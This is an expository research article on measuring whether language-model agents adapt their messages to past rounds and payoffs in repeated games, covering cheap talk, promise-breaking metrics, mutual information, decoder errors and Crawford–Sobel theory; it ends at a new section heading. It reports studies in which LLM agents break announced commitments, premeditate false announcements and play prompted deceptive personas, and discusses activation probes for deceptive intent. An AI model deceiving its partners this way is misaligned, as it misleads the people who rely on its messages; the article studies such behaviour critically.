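# Testing whether language-model agents adapt what they say to past interactions and incentives

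## What adaptation means, and why it is hard to tell from prompt sensitivity

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a written description of a situation and uses the model's reply as a message to send or an action to take. Such agents now sell, advise and negotiate, often with the same partner over many rounds. Anyone who relies on one will want to know whether it changes what it says because of past interactions and incentives, or only because someone reworded its instructions.

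Suppose an agent sells one buyer a refurbished laptop each week. In the first week it writes that the battery lasts ten hours. The buyer times it at six hours and complains. In the second week the agent writes "about six hours". Did being caught cause the change?

The transcript alone cannot settle this. We also need second-week messages from a run that is identical except that the buyer never timed the battery. We need many messages from each run, because a language model samples its words and a single message could be due to chance. If the agent tells the truth just as often when nobody has caught it, the complaint had no effect. If it tells the truth only after the complaint, the complaint had an effect, but the reason is still unclear. The agent may have used the complaint as evidence about this buyer, or it may have reacted to having a few dozen extra words, perhaps including "misleading",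 just before its next message.

### Repeated games and cheap talk

Economists model a relationship like this as a repeated game. In each round, the players make choices, and each receives a payoff in points or money that depends on everyone's choices. The same players then play again, having seen what happened. The incentive structure is how each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices, including the later effects of what they do now.

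The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, steady cooperation earns 30 points over ten rounds, while steady defection earns 14 (5 once, then 1 nine times). Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, because the partner has no round left in which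 to respond, so it matters whether the players know which round is the last.

Players can sometimes send each other a message before they choose. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it doesn't affect anyone's payoff, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it at the time. The seller's claim of ten hours was cheap talk until the buyer had a stopwatch to check it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the conditions under which such messages can carry information. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) point out in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that because cheap talk leaves the payoffs unchanged, it can change what agents express about their intentions without changing their incentives.

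### The past arrives as text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the program around it draws one. So an agent in a repeated game is, formally, a probability distribution over messages:

P(m | I, u, h)

Here m is the message, I the instructions, u the payoffs, and h the history of messages, actions and payoffs shown to the agent. Game theorists describe players in much the same way. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) defines an agent's intention as a decision rule that maps past histories to current actions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats the history in the prompt as data that the model uses to form a prediction about its opponent, roughly as in Bayesian inference. On either account, an agent adapts if P changes when h or u changes.

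The difficulty is that a model receives I, u and h together, in one string of text that somebody has written. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), an early study that later work often returns to, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play two-option games over ten rounds. Before each round, a program combined the rules, a list of past choices and points, and a question into a single prompt, and the model answered with one letter. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 played an opponent that defected once and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after the defection.

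GPT-4's weights, the numbers set by training, did not change between those rounds. It learned about the opponent only from its context, the text it was given, which included the history of earlier rounds. Because that history was part of the prompt, any reaction to it was also a reaction to the prompt. Asking whether an agent reacted to experience or to its prompt therefore can't separate adaptation from prompt sensitivity. The distinction has to be between changes to the text that should affect the agent's behavior and changes that should not.

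If r is a way of putting the game into words, the model computes P(m | r(I, u, h)). An experimenter can keep r and change the history h or the payoffs u, or keep h and u and change r. Adaptation is a change in what an agent says that is caused by the content of past rounds or by the payoffs, and that survives changes of wording that leave both the same. Prompt sensitivity is a change in behaviour caused by features of the prompt that alter neither the payoffs nor the facts of past play.

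An agent can be prompt-sensitive and also adapt. Suppose the history is presented as a table, and the seller exaggerates in 60% of its messages when nobody has caught it and in 20% when the buyer has. When the same two histories are written as prose, the rates are 90% and 50%. This agent is prompt-sensitive, because switching from table to prose raises both rates by 30 points. It also adapts, because being caught lowers the rate by 40 points in either format. If the prose rates had instead been 60% and 58%, the apparent effect of being caught would have depended almost entirely on the table format.

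Some cases are hard to classify as either adaptation or prompt sensitivity. In *When Agents Lie*, an experiment on broken promises, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent write a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment of every partner after each round. Their program pasted these notes into the next round's planning prompt. If the agent then changes its announcement, the design does not separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the wording of the agent's own note.

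Instructions can also change a model's behaviour, which makes adaptation harder to identify. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design-level changes, which alter the substance of a simulation, from representation-level changes, which only present the same substance differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applies a version of this distinction to twelve small open models. Design-level changes, such as a selfish persona or a moralising description of the options, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while representation-level changes did so in 8 of 71. A model that acts selfishly when told to be selfish is not making a mistake, but the shift is not evidence of adaptation because neither the payoffs nor the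 past interactions have changed.

A result from Akata and colleagues is harder to classify. When they told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. Strictly, this is prompt sensitivity, because the added sentence changes no payoff and no recorded fact. But it does change what a recorded defection is evidence of, so a sensible reader would take it into account too. In practice, a test can avoid this problem by holding such sentences fixed while varying the history.

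### Rival explanations

At least four things other than adaptation could have produced the seller's honest second message.

The agent may have reacted to surface cues. The word "misleading" may make the next message sound like careful customer-service prose, whoever the complaint was about. Testing the agent with a complaint that uses the same vocabulary about a different shop's laptop would help show whether this happened. Single words can have effects this large. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found three open models that cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when asked for an action with no reasoning. Cooperation stayed at about 90% or above when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs. It fell to between 36% and 52% when they replaced the words Cooperate and Defect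 with Circle and Square.

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its vocabulary. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona once as plain prose and once as a bullet list, and cooperation between two such agents differed by 76 percentage points. In DeepSeek-V3.2 the gap was about one point. Showing GPT-5.2 the same history in a different form had a smaller effect, mostly moving cooperation by less than 10 points, but that result comes from one game and concerns what agents do, not what they say. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that writing the same game's payoffs in different units, which should change nothing, shifted cooperation in five commercial models.

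A model may also appear to adapt because it recognizes a familiar game. Training text contains many Prisoner's Dilemmas, and presumably many stories of dishonest merchants who get caught and reform, so a model could reproduce the usual next step whatever the payoffs in the prompt. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task, it cooperated in every round if the program always chose the most likely next word, and in about half the rounds, very erratically, if the program sampled.

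Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it could still gain by defecting. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, that last-round defection would have looked like a standard response to incentives.

Experimenters often try to disguise a game so that the model won't recognise it. For instance, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game and calls the two actions blue and yellow. But the model may still recognise the game from its pattern of payoffs. Asking the model whether it recognises the game does not help much either, since in Bin Tareaf's data the answers predicted none of the behaviour.

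The agent's own last output can also affect what it says next. The first sales pitch is still in the context when the model writes the second, and models have tendencies both to copy such text and to avoid it. The tendency to copy is better documented. *DeLoop* (2026) describes repeated actions as a known failure of language-model agents that persists even when the agent gets summaries designed to preserve its past actions.

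*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the tendency in six very small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. It compared how likely a model was to issue a particular command to a software tool before any attempt and after the transcript recorded that the command had failed. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the presence of the command's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The figure should not be applied to current frontier models writing sales pitches, because the study tested tool calls and the copying component weakened as the models grew.

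A tendency to avoid repeating the most recent action would produce a different pattern, in which the model keeps switching. Lorè and colleagues ran ten-round games without messages and found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, changed its action at every opportunity in 91.5% of its trajectories. Chance cannot explain this, because a player who picks one action with probability p, independently each round, switches at an expected rate of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Incentives cannot easily explain it either, because the alternation appeared even in a game where one action was always best. Very often both players alternated in step, which also rules out tit-for-tat, since two players who copy each other from a matching start never switch. Avoidance would fit the data, but the researchers mention it without testing it.

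These two tendencies would have opposite effects on the seller. Copying would make it repeat the ten-hour claim, hiding a real response to being caught. Avoidance would make it drop the claim in week two whether or not the buyer had complained, which could be mistaken for a response to being caught.

The last alternative explanation is drift. The prompt in week two is longer than in week one, with the instructions further from its end, and behaviour may change for that reason alone. The evidence for drift is thinner than for the other explanations, though Lorè and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model's consistency can deteriorate over an exchange. But drift is a possible explanation for any trend across rounds. Shi and colleagues studied a game in which one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, and measured how often GPT-5.2 took an action other than the one it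 had publicly announced. This rate rose from 10% in the opening round to over 30% four rounds later. They read this as GPT-5.2 learning to exploit the others' willingness to sacrifice. They may well be right, but the lengthening transcript could produce the same curve. Only comparing histories of equal length but different content, at the same round, could distinguish the two explanations.

### Adapting messages and adapting actions

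Most of these experiments measure what agents do rather than what they say. Akata and colleagues collected single-letter responses. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) swapped the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that language models changed their play in response, though less ably than people. Lorè and colleagues let their agents exchange messages, but their outcome measure is still the stability of actions. Actions could stand in for messages only if the two changed together.

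An agent's announcements can change while its actions stay the same. Shi and colleagues recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action separately. In one of their games, five diners split a bill. Each diner is always better off ordering the expensive meal, although everyone does better if all order the cheap one. In groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, both models ordered the expensive meal in every round. They announced the cheap one about nine times in ten in the first round, but three rounds later every announcement was true. The agents' trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but their orders and payoffs did not change, so a log of the orders alone would have missed the change in what they said.

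It is still unclear whether this is adaptation in the strict sense. In groups of only Claude agents, commitment breaking in the same game fell from 100% to 6% after a single round. This is about the closest published evidence to the case of the laptop seller. Shi and colleagues say such rapid declines fit learning from bad outcomes but could also reflect "prompt-sensitive heuristics".

### Three claims of different strength

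People mean different things when they say that an agent "adapts". The weakest claim is that the agent's behaviour responds to the history or the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues found fairly direct evidence of this in agents' actions. They used replay, which means showing an agent a fixed, recorded history with one element changed and sampling or scoring only its next response. In all four of their models, the effect of a cooperative or selfish message on the steadiness of the next choices depended on what the partner had just done.

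*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games* provides weaker evidence. It reports that two small open models adapted their strategies in Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, once they had the complete game history and could talk to each other, and that communication was the main driver. But this compares having both a history and a way to communicate with having neither, so it doesn't show whether a different history would have led to different play.

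A stronger claim is that the response goes in the direction that serves the agent's goal. In Bin Tareaf's bargaining experiment, one player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally earns nothing, but in an altered version it earned 40 points, so a player trying to maximize points should refuse any offer below 40. Of twelve models, one set its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept, at 40. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, so it responded to the new payoffs, but in a way that would earn it fewer points.

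Judging whether behaviour changed in the right direction also requires knowing the goal, which many prompts leave unstated. When GPT-4 refused to forgive an opponent that kept cooperating regardless, it maximised its own points but lowered the two players' combined total.

The strongest claim is that the response carries over to wordings and partners outside the experiment, where the agent will actually be used. To count as adaptation, an effect must already survive the rewordings an experimenter tries. Akata and colleagues began to test the stronger claim for wording by reordering and relabelling the options, changing points to dollars or coins, and adding cover stories. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in nearly every version.

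Adapting to different partners may be the harder test. In the bill-splitting game, five copies of Llama-4-Maverick earned 2.99 points each per round by ordering cheaply. When a single Llama agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it went along with their announcements of cheap meals, but the GPT-5.2 agents did not keep to them. The Llama agent earned 0.82 points per round, compared with 2.37 for the GPT-5.2 agents, and the gap persisted through all ten rounds.

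## Turning messages into measurable outcomes

To find out whether the buyer's complaint changed the laptop seller's messages, an experimenter has to turn them into numbers and compare the two runs. This is easiest when a message makes a claim about something the experiment also records. A program can compare the claimed battery life with the measured one, or an announced action with the action that followed. For vaguer qualities such as friendliness, researchers often have another language model grade the transcripts, which adds the grader's errors to the agent's. Without a grader, the same program gives the same answer each time it is run on the same transcripts, although that answer may still be wrong.

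### Plans, announcements and actions

In the repeated games run by Shi and colleagues, each agent began a round by writing a private plan covering its intended action, its public announcement and how it would react to the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. After all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action, and only the actions affected the payoffs. Each announcement contained a labelled choice, such as "cheap", and a sentence of free text, so a program could compare labels without interpreting the sentence.

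Promise deception means announcing an action that differs from the plan, while commitment breaking means taking an action that differs from the announcement. A diner who plans to order the expensive meal, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one does both. If the diner plans and announces the cheap meal but then orders the expensive one, that is only commitment breaking, and Shi and colleagues call this case an impulsive deviation.

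The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement already differed from the plan:

premeditation rate = (cases where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where action ≠ announcement)

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke its commitment in 29.2% of cases. In 1.3% of all cases, it broke its commitment and had also announced something different from its plan, so the premeditation rate was 1.3/29.2, or about 4.5%. In the Diner's Dilemma, a bill-splitting game, nearly all of its broken commitments were premeditated.

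The rate is undefined for an agent that keeps every commitment, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in a game that rewards a group according to its least hard-working member. If changing the history makes an agent much more honest, the rate in the honest condition will be based on very few broken commitments. The formula also doesn't fully match the researchers' description. If an agent plans to contribute 0 tokens, announces 5 and contributes 3, the formula counts this as premeditated, but the description excludes it because the agent did not contribute what it planned. The two are equivalent only when there are two actions to choose from.

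"Impulsive" is also a slightly unfair label, because an agent that announces it will volunteer and then hears four others announce the same has a good reason to change its mind. Promise deception has a similar problem, since most agents hear other announcements after writing their plan but before making their own announcement. The agent that announces first hears none in between, so its announcements give a cleaner comparison.

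A more basic difficulty is that the plan is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the action. Shi and colleagues accept this and describe the premeditation rate as self-reported. Their program also showed each agent its plan again before both the announcement and the action, so an agent that tends to repeat text in its context would follow its plan more often. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Hiding the plan in some runs would show how much of the agreement between plan and later behavior depends on the agent rereading its plan.

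### When the experimenter writes the promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study of single-round games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the plan and assigned the announcement. They told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual action, so every model had the same promises to keep or break. On average, the nine models broke 56.6% of them.

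That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The study covered every possible combination of announcements, so each of a model's own possible announcements should come up equally often. A model that chose its action without regard to its announcement would break half of its promises in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six options, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini scored 66.7% at all three group sizes. This doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini ignored its announcements, but a model could break that many promises without intending to deceive.

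The study also sorted broken promises by who gained from them, assuming that everyone else kept their word. On average, models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Some of this gap may reflect restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games. For example, breaking a promise for profit always harms the group in the bill-splitting game and never does in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A test of restraint would have to vary the harm to others within a single game.

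### How many bits a message carries

Counting broken promises requires a message that names an action. Mutual information is more general. It measures how much a reader's uncertainty about something, such as the sender's next action, falls once the reader has seen the message:

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Here H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) is the uncertainty about the action before reading the message, and H(A | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

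Suppose an agent cooperates in half of all rounds. It sends a promise to cooperate before 90% of the rounds in which it cooperates and 10% of the rounds in which it defects. Before reading the message, its partner has one bit of uncertainty about what the agent will do. The chance of cooperation is 90% after a promise and 10% otherwise. In both cases, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the message carries about 0.53 bits of information. If the agent sends the promise equally often in both kinds of round, the chance of cooperation stays at 50% and the message carries no information.

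*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) applied this measure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents all ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and each game lasted 30 rounds. The program flipped each chosen action with 10% probability, so a partner who saw a defection could not tell whether it was deliberate. After choosing an action, each agent could write one sentence, which its partner read before choosing in the next round. The researchers measured how much that sentence reduced uncertainty about the sender's next action, given the action the partner had just seen.

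If an agent always repeated its previous move and always described that move in its message, its messages would predict its next move perfectly. But leaving aside the flips, a partner who had seen the previous move would learn nothing from them. Conditioning on the visible action removes this overlap between the message and what the partner just saw, but not the overlap with older rounds that the partner may also remember.

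A neutral agent's messages carried 0.49 bits, a benevolent agent's 0.50 and a deceptive agent's 0.02. The deceptive agent promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which it defected and in 75% of those in which it cooperated, so a promise hardly helped its partner to predict anything. If such an agent defects in four rounds out of five, the formula above gives about 0.02 bits for those percentages. (They pair a message with the action in the same round instead of the next one, so this is only a rough check on the published figure.)

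The prompt gave the agents these personas. It told the deceptive agent to care more about its own payoff and that it might "consider how to mislead or deceive" its opponent, and it told the benevolent agent that it did not wish to deceive. The drop of almost half a bit is therefore an effect of instructions. It is evidence that the measure can detect a difference in how agents communicate, but not that agents adapt. Testing for adaptation would require keeping the persona fixed and comparing the bits after different histories or under different payoffs.

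### Broken promises can be informative

Mutual information does not always approach zero when an agent lies, although Tirapongprasert and colleagues expected it to. It approaches zero if the agent makes the same promise whatever it is about to do. But if the agent reliably announces the opposite of what it will do, mutual information stays well above zero, because a partner can learn to infer the action from the message. The table shows three senders that each cooperate in half of all rounds.

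| Sender | Promises before cooperating | Promises before defecting | Promises broken | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Same message either way | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Mostly inverted | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

In the Diner's Dilemma, Shi and colleagues found that groups made up only of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their commitments in about 98% of cases, almost always by announcing the expensive dish and then choosing the cheap one. A partner who assumed the opposite of each announcement would have predicted the order nearly every time. Calling this deception seems odd, since everyone at the table was better off than if the agents had kept their promises.

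However, a partner could have done just as well by ignoring the messages and always predicting the cheap dish. The agents' average payoff was 2.99, compared with 3.00 when everyone orders cheaply, which implies that only about one order in a hundred was expensive. With orders this predictable, a message could remove at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the Llama agents' announcements could not have been very informative in the technical sense.

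The same limitation can hide a real change in communication. In the mixed groups of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, commitment breaking disappeared within a few rounds, even though the agents still ordered the expensive dish every time. The mutual information between announcement and order was zero throughout because the order never varied, so an experimenter who relied on that measure alone would have missed the change. It makes sense to report both measures, along with how often the agent took each action.

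### Small samples and the receiver's side

An estimate of mutual information from a finite sample cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. If messages and actions are unrelated, the average estimate is roughly (k − 1)(l − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where k is the number of kinds of message, l the number of actions and N the number of message–action pairs. With two kinds of message, two actions and 100 pairs, this is about 0.007 bits, which is too small to matter. With twenty kinds of message, two actions and 60 pairs, it is about 0.23 bits, which could be mistaken for a real relationship.

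The usual remedy is to shuffle the messages, recompute the measure many times and check whether the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) did this for receivers in *When Numbers Start Talking*. Pairs of agents running on one of four models exchanged lists of ten numbers with no assigned meaning before playing a two-player game. The researchers measured the mutual information between an agent's action and the most frequent number in the list it had received. They shuffled whole streams of messages between runs because rounds within a run are not independent, and shuffling messages one by one would understate how high the measure can get by chance.

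In one-shot games, numbers from an ordinary random number generator had no detectable effect in any of 53 testable combinations of model, game, personalities and number format. Numbers that agents wrote as messages had a detectable effect in 21 of 60 combinations, when chance alone would produce about 3. This is good evidence that receivers responded to something in the numbers. But agents' numbers also had an effect in 23 of 57 combinations when the prompt asked only for random numbers and didn't mention communicating. So a receiver's response does not show that the sender was trying to communicate.

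Each condition had 96 combinations, and over a third of them were untestable because the receiver always took the same action or there were fewer than 60 pairs. The same problem arose with Llama, and it is a good reason to run a pilot and choose payoffs under which agents vary their actions.

Buscemi and colleagues also found that the numbers often came from the payoff table. In a game where mutual cooperation paid 5 points, the number 5 made up 65% of what GPT-4o sent in decimal form in one-shot play. An agent that writes more sevens when a payoff changes from 5 to 7 may therefore be copying digits from the prompt rather than responding to the incentive.

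### A decoder that misread the messages

Most messages are free text, which must be converted into categories or quantities before a program can compute anything from them. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) describe how this conversion went wrong in their own study.

In the team's experiment, a sender saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message to a receiver, who couldn't see the number and wanted to guess it. The sender wanted the guess to be somewhat too high. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that such a sender will reveal only which of several intervals contains the number, with fewer intervals as the conflict of interest grows. The team wanted to score how much each message revealed about the number, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

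The receiver was a statistical program, or decoder, that used a single straight-line regression to estimate the hidden number from the first number in each message. The team chose this method before collecting any data. It worked well at first because the senders mostly wrote bare numbers such as 0.0592.

The researchers then added a condition in which they told the sender how many intervals the theory predicts. The messages changed format, with some senders writing "Interval 7" and others writing that the number was in [0.51, 0.74]. The decoder converted the first to 7.0 and the second to 0.51. These are neighbouring intervals in the seven-interval solution, but their decoded values were more than six units apart on a scale that should have run from 0 to 1. The decoder then fitted one line to the values from both formats.

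GPT-5.5's results show how large the error could be. In 80% of its 200 messages under the smallest conflict of interest, it stated the theoretical intervals to six decimal places. Yet the decoder reported that it used two intervals and gave it an information score of only 0.170. The error made the results suggest the opposite of the paper's central claim, that stronger models can produce the theoretical solution when given its size.

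The usual safeguards did not catch this error. The team had fixed its analysis in advance, which guards against choosing a flattering one, and had tested the decoder on different messages from those used to fit it, which guards against overfitting. Neither precaution can reveal that a program has treated a label as a quantity.

A much simpler check, which uses no fitted model, exposed the problem. The researchers used a regular expression, a pattern for finding text of a given form, to extract any interval stated in a message. They then checked whether the interval matched one of the theoretical intervals to within 0.005 and whether it contained the true number. They also repaired the decoder by giving each format its own rule. It now reads an interval as its midpoint, a plain value through a regression as before, and a label such as "Interval 7" as a category. With this change, GPT-5.5's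 result became six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the theoretical 0.529. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that any benchmark that depends on a fitted decoder also needs a measurement that does not.

The team also tried a more sophisticated decoder, but it was no safer. It used only sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's general meaning. Embeddings preserve the value of a string like 0.0592 poorly, so the decoder mistook almost complete disclosure for nearly meaningless talk. It failed an easy test that the team had set in advance. When sender and receiver want the same guess, the sender states the hidden number exactly, and any competent decoder should recover it. The number-reading decoder passed this test but later failed on intervals, which the test messages didn't contain, so a test with known answers has to include every format that agents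 actually use.

The program that counted intervals had a separate fault, which the team found by testing it on simulated senders. It added a penalty of about 5.3 for each interval to avoid finding structure in noise, but the total variation in 200 guesses between 0 and 1 is only about 17. For a perfect seven-interval sender, a seven-interval fit scored about 37, all of it penalty, while a two-interval fit scored about 15, including the remaining error. Since the program chose the lowest score, it could never return more than two intervals. The corrected version had to recover a known number of intervals from a simulated sender, and to find just one when the simulated messages were meaningless.

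Similar mistakes are easy to make with messages in repeated games. One of Tirapongprasert and colleagues' neutral agents wrote, "I'm playing Defect this round, but I hope we can both cooperate". A pattern that searched only for the word "cooperate" would count this honest announcement as a promise to cooperate, and then as a lie when the agent defected. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a labelled choice alongside the free text, though the two may not match.

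Text patterns also miss messages in unexpected formats. If a complaint makes the laptop seller write longer and vaguer messages, the program may fail to parse messages more often in the complaint condition. Dropping the failures would then bias the comparison, so an experimenter should report the failure rate for each condition and read a sample of the unparsed messages.

### Private reasoning and activations as evidence of intent

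An agent can adapt what it says without intending to deceive, so a test of adaptation does not strictly need evidence of intent. Researchers still want that evidence because a broken promise could come from a plan to mislead, a change of mind or a failure to consider the promise.

The most obvious evidence of whether a model knowingly broke a promise is the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models the majority showed little or no acknowledgement that the model was breaking its word. In the repeated games, over 90% of broken commitments were premeditated in the conditions where agents broke them most. Different models and games may explain some of this contrast, but the prompts also differed. The repeated-game prompt asked for an intended action and a planned announcement,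 while the single-round prompt assigned the announcement and asked only for an action with "brief reasoning". A model may have considered its promise without mentioning it in a brief explanation.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for intent both in the reasoning text and inside the network. The random flips let them compare two kinds of rounds in which the partner saw a broken promise. In the first, the deceptive agent promised cooperation but chose to defect. In the second, it chose to cooperate as promised, but the program flipped its action.

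The researchers scored their classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier that used the words and word pairs in the private reasoning scored 0.50. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, scored 1.00. A classifier given facts from the prompt, such as past actions and the round number, scored 0.76. They concluded that the network represents deceptive intent that its written reasoning does not reveal.

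The evidence is weaker than those scores suggest. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental defections, and the precision of the result depends on those 25 cases, even though, as the researchers point out, the imbalance does not by itself distort AUC. The confidence interval for the reasoning classifier runs from 0.36 to 0.65, so the text may contain a modest signal that a word-counting method could not learn from so few examples. Even if the probe classified all 25 cases correctly and the cases were independent, its true failure rate could still be about 11%.

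It is also doubtful that the probe detected deception. The researchers recorded the activations at the point where the model declares its action. A network that is about to write "Defect" must represent that choice, so a probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the action alone. The agent also chose its action before writing that round's message, so the probe may have picked up a decision to defect that came before the promise. To show an intent to deceive, a probe would have to distinguish an agent that defects after a false promise from one that defects after openly saying it will.

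*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) guards against this sort of shortcut. It trains probes on identical factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and leaves out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement. The probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word is "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. In a repeated game, the equivalent would be to record activations before the model names its action. Even then, the probe may learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest, and an agent that starts lying because of its payoffs will not have received one.

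Probes also transfer unreliably. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use software tools, cites earlier findings that detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and cautions against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. This is a particular problem when comparing messages sent after different histories, because a probe trained on first-round messages may give different scores in the tenth round due to the longer transcript, even if the agent's intentions are the same.

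## Changing the payoffs: does the message follow the incentive?

The laptop seller presumably claimed ten hours because a longer battery life makes a sale more likely. To test this, an experimenter can change only how the seller earns money. In one version of the prompt, the seller earns a commission on each laptop sold. In another, it earns a fixed weekly fee regardless of sales. In both versions, the battery lasts six hours, the rest of the wording is identical, and there are no earlier rounds. If the seller claims more hours when it earns a commission, the payoffs caused the difference.

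The size of the difference is harder to predict. A seller on commission might do best by claiming seven hours, or ten, or by saying only that the battery is "good". Without a prediction, an experimenter can show that messages change with payoffs, but not whether the changes benefit the seller. Economic theory provides a prediction for one simple kind of game.

### Why a biased sender should be vague

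The prediction comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the theory mentioned earlier of a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to guess it. In its most common version, the number ω, called the state, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver's guess is an action a. Their payoffs are:

receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

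The bias b is how far above the state the sender wants the action to be.

If b is above zero, plain honesty is unstable. Against a receiver who believes every number, the sender does best by stating ω + b. Once the receiver learns to subtract b, the sender does best by adding 2b, and so on. A message that names only a broad range can be stable, because naming the next range up may push the action higher than even the sender wants.

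Suppose the sender names one of N intervals, with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. The receiver's best action is then the midpoint of the named interval. A sender whose state falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring intervals, or else senders just to one side of it would gain by naming the other one. The ideal action for that sender, t_j + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

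t_j + b = ½ [ (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N can only be as large as this condition allows:

N(N − 1) < 1/(2b)

If b = 0.04, the right-hand side is 12.5. At most four intervals are possible, because 4 × 3 = 12 is below that limit and 5 × 4 = 20 is above it. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each interval is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. At 0.18, for example, the sender would like an action of 0.22, and the midpoints of the intervals on either side, 0.095 and 0.345, are both 0.125 away from it.

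This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is not the only one. With the same bias there are also equilibria with three intervals, two, or just one, in which case the message says nothing. The theory therefore sets a ceiling: a sender that uses two intervals is consistent with it, but a sender that reveals more than four intervals' worth is not. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original general proof and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.)

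### Models state the truth plus their bias

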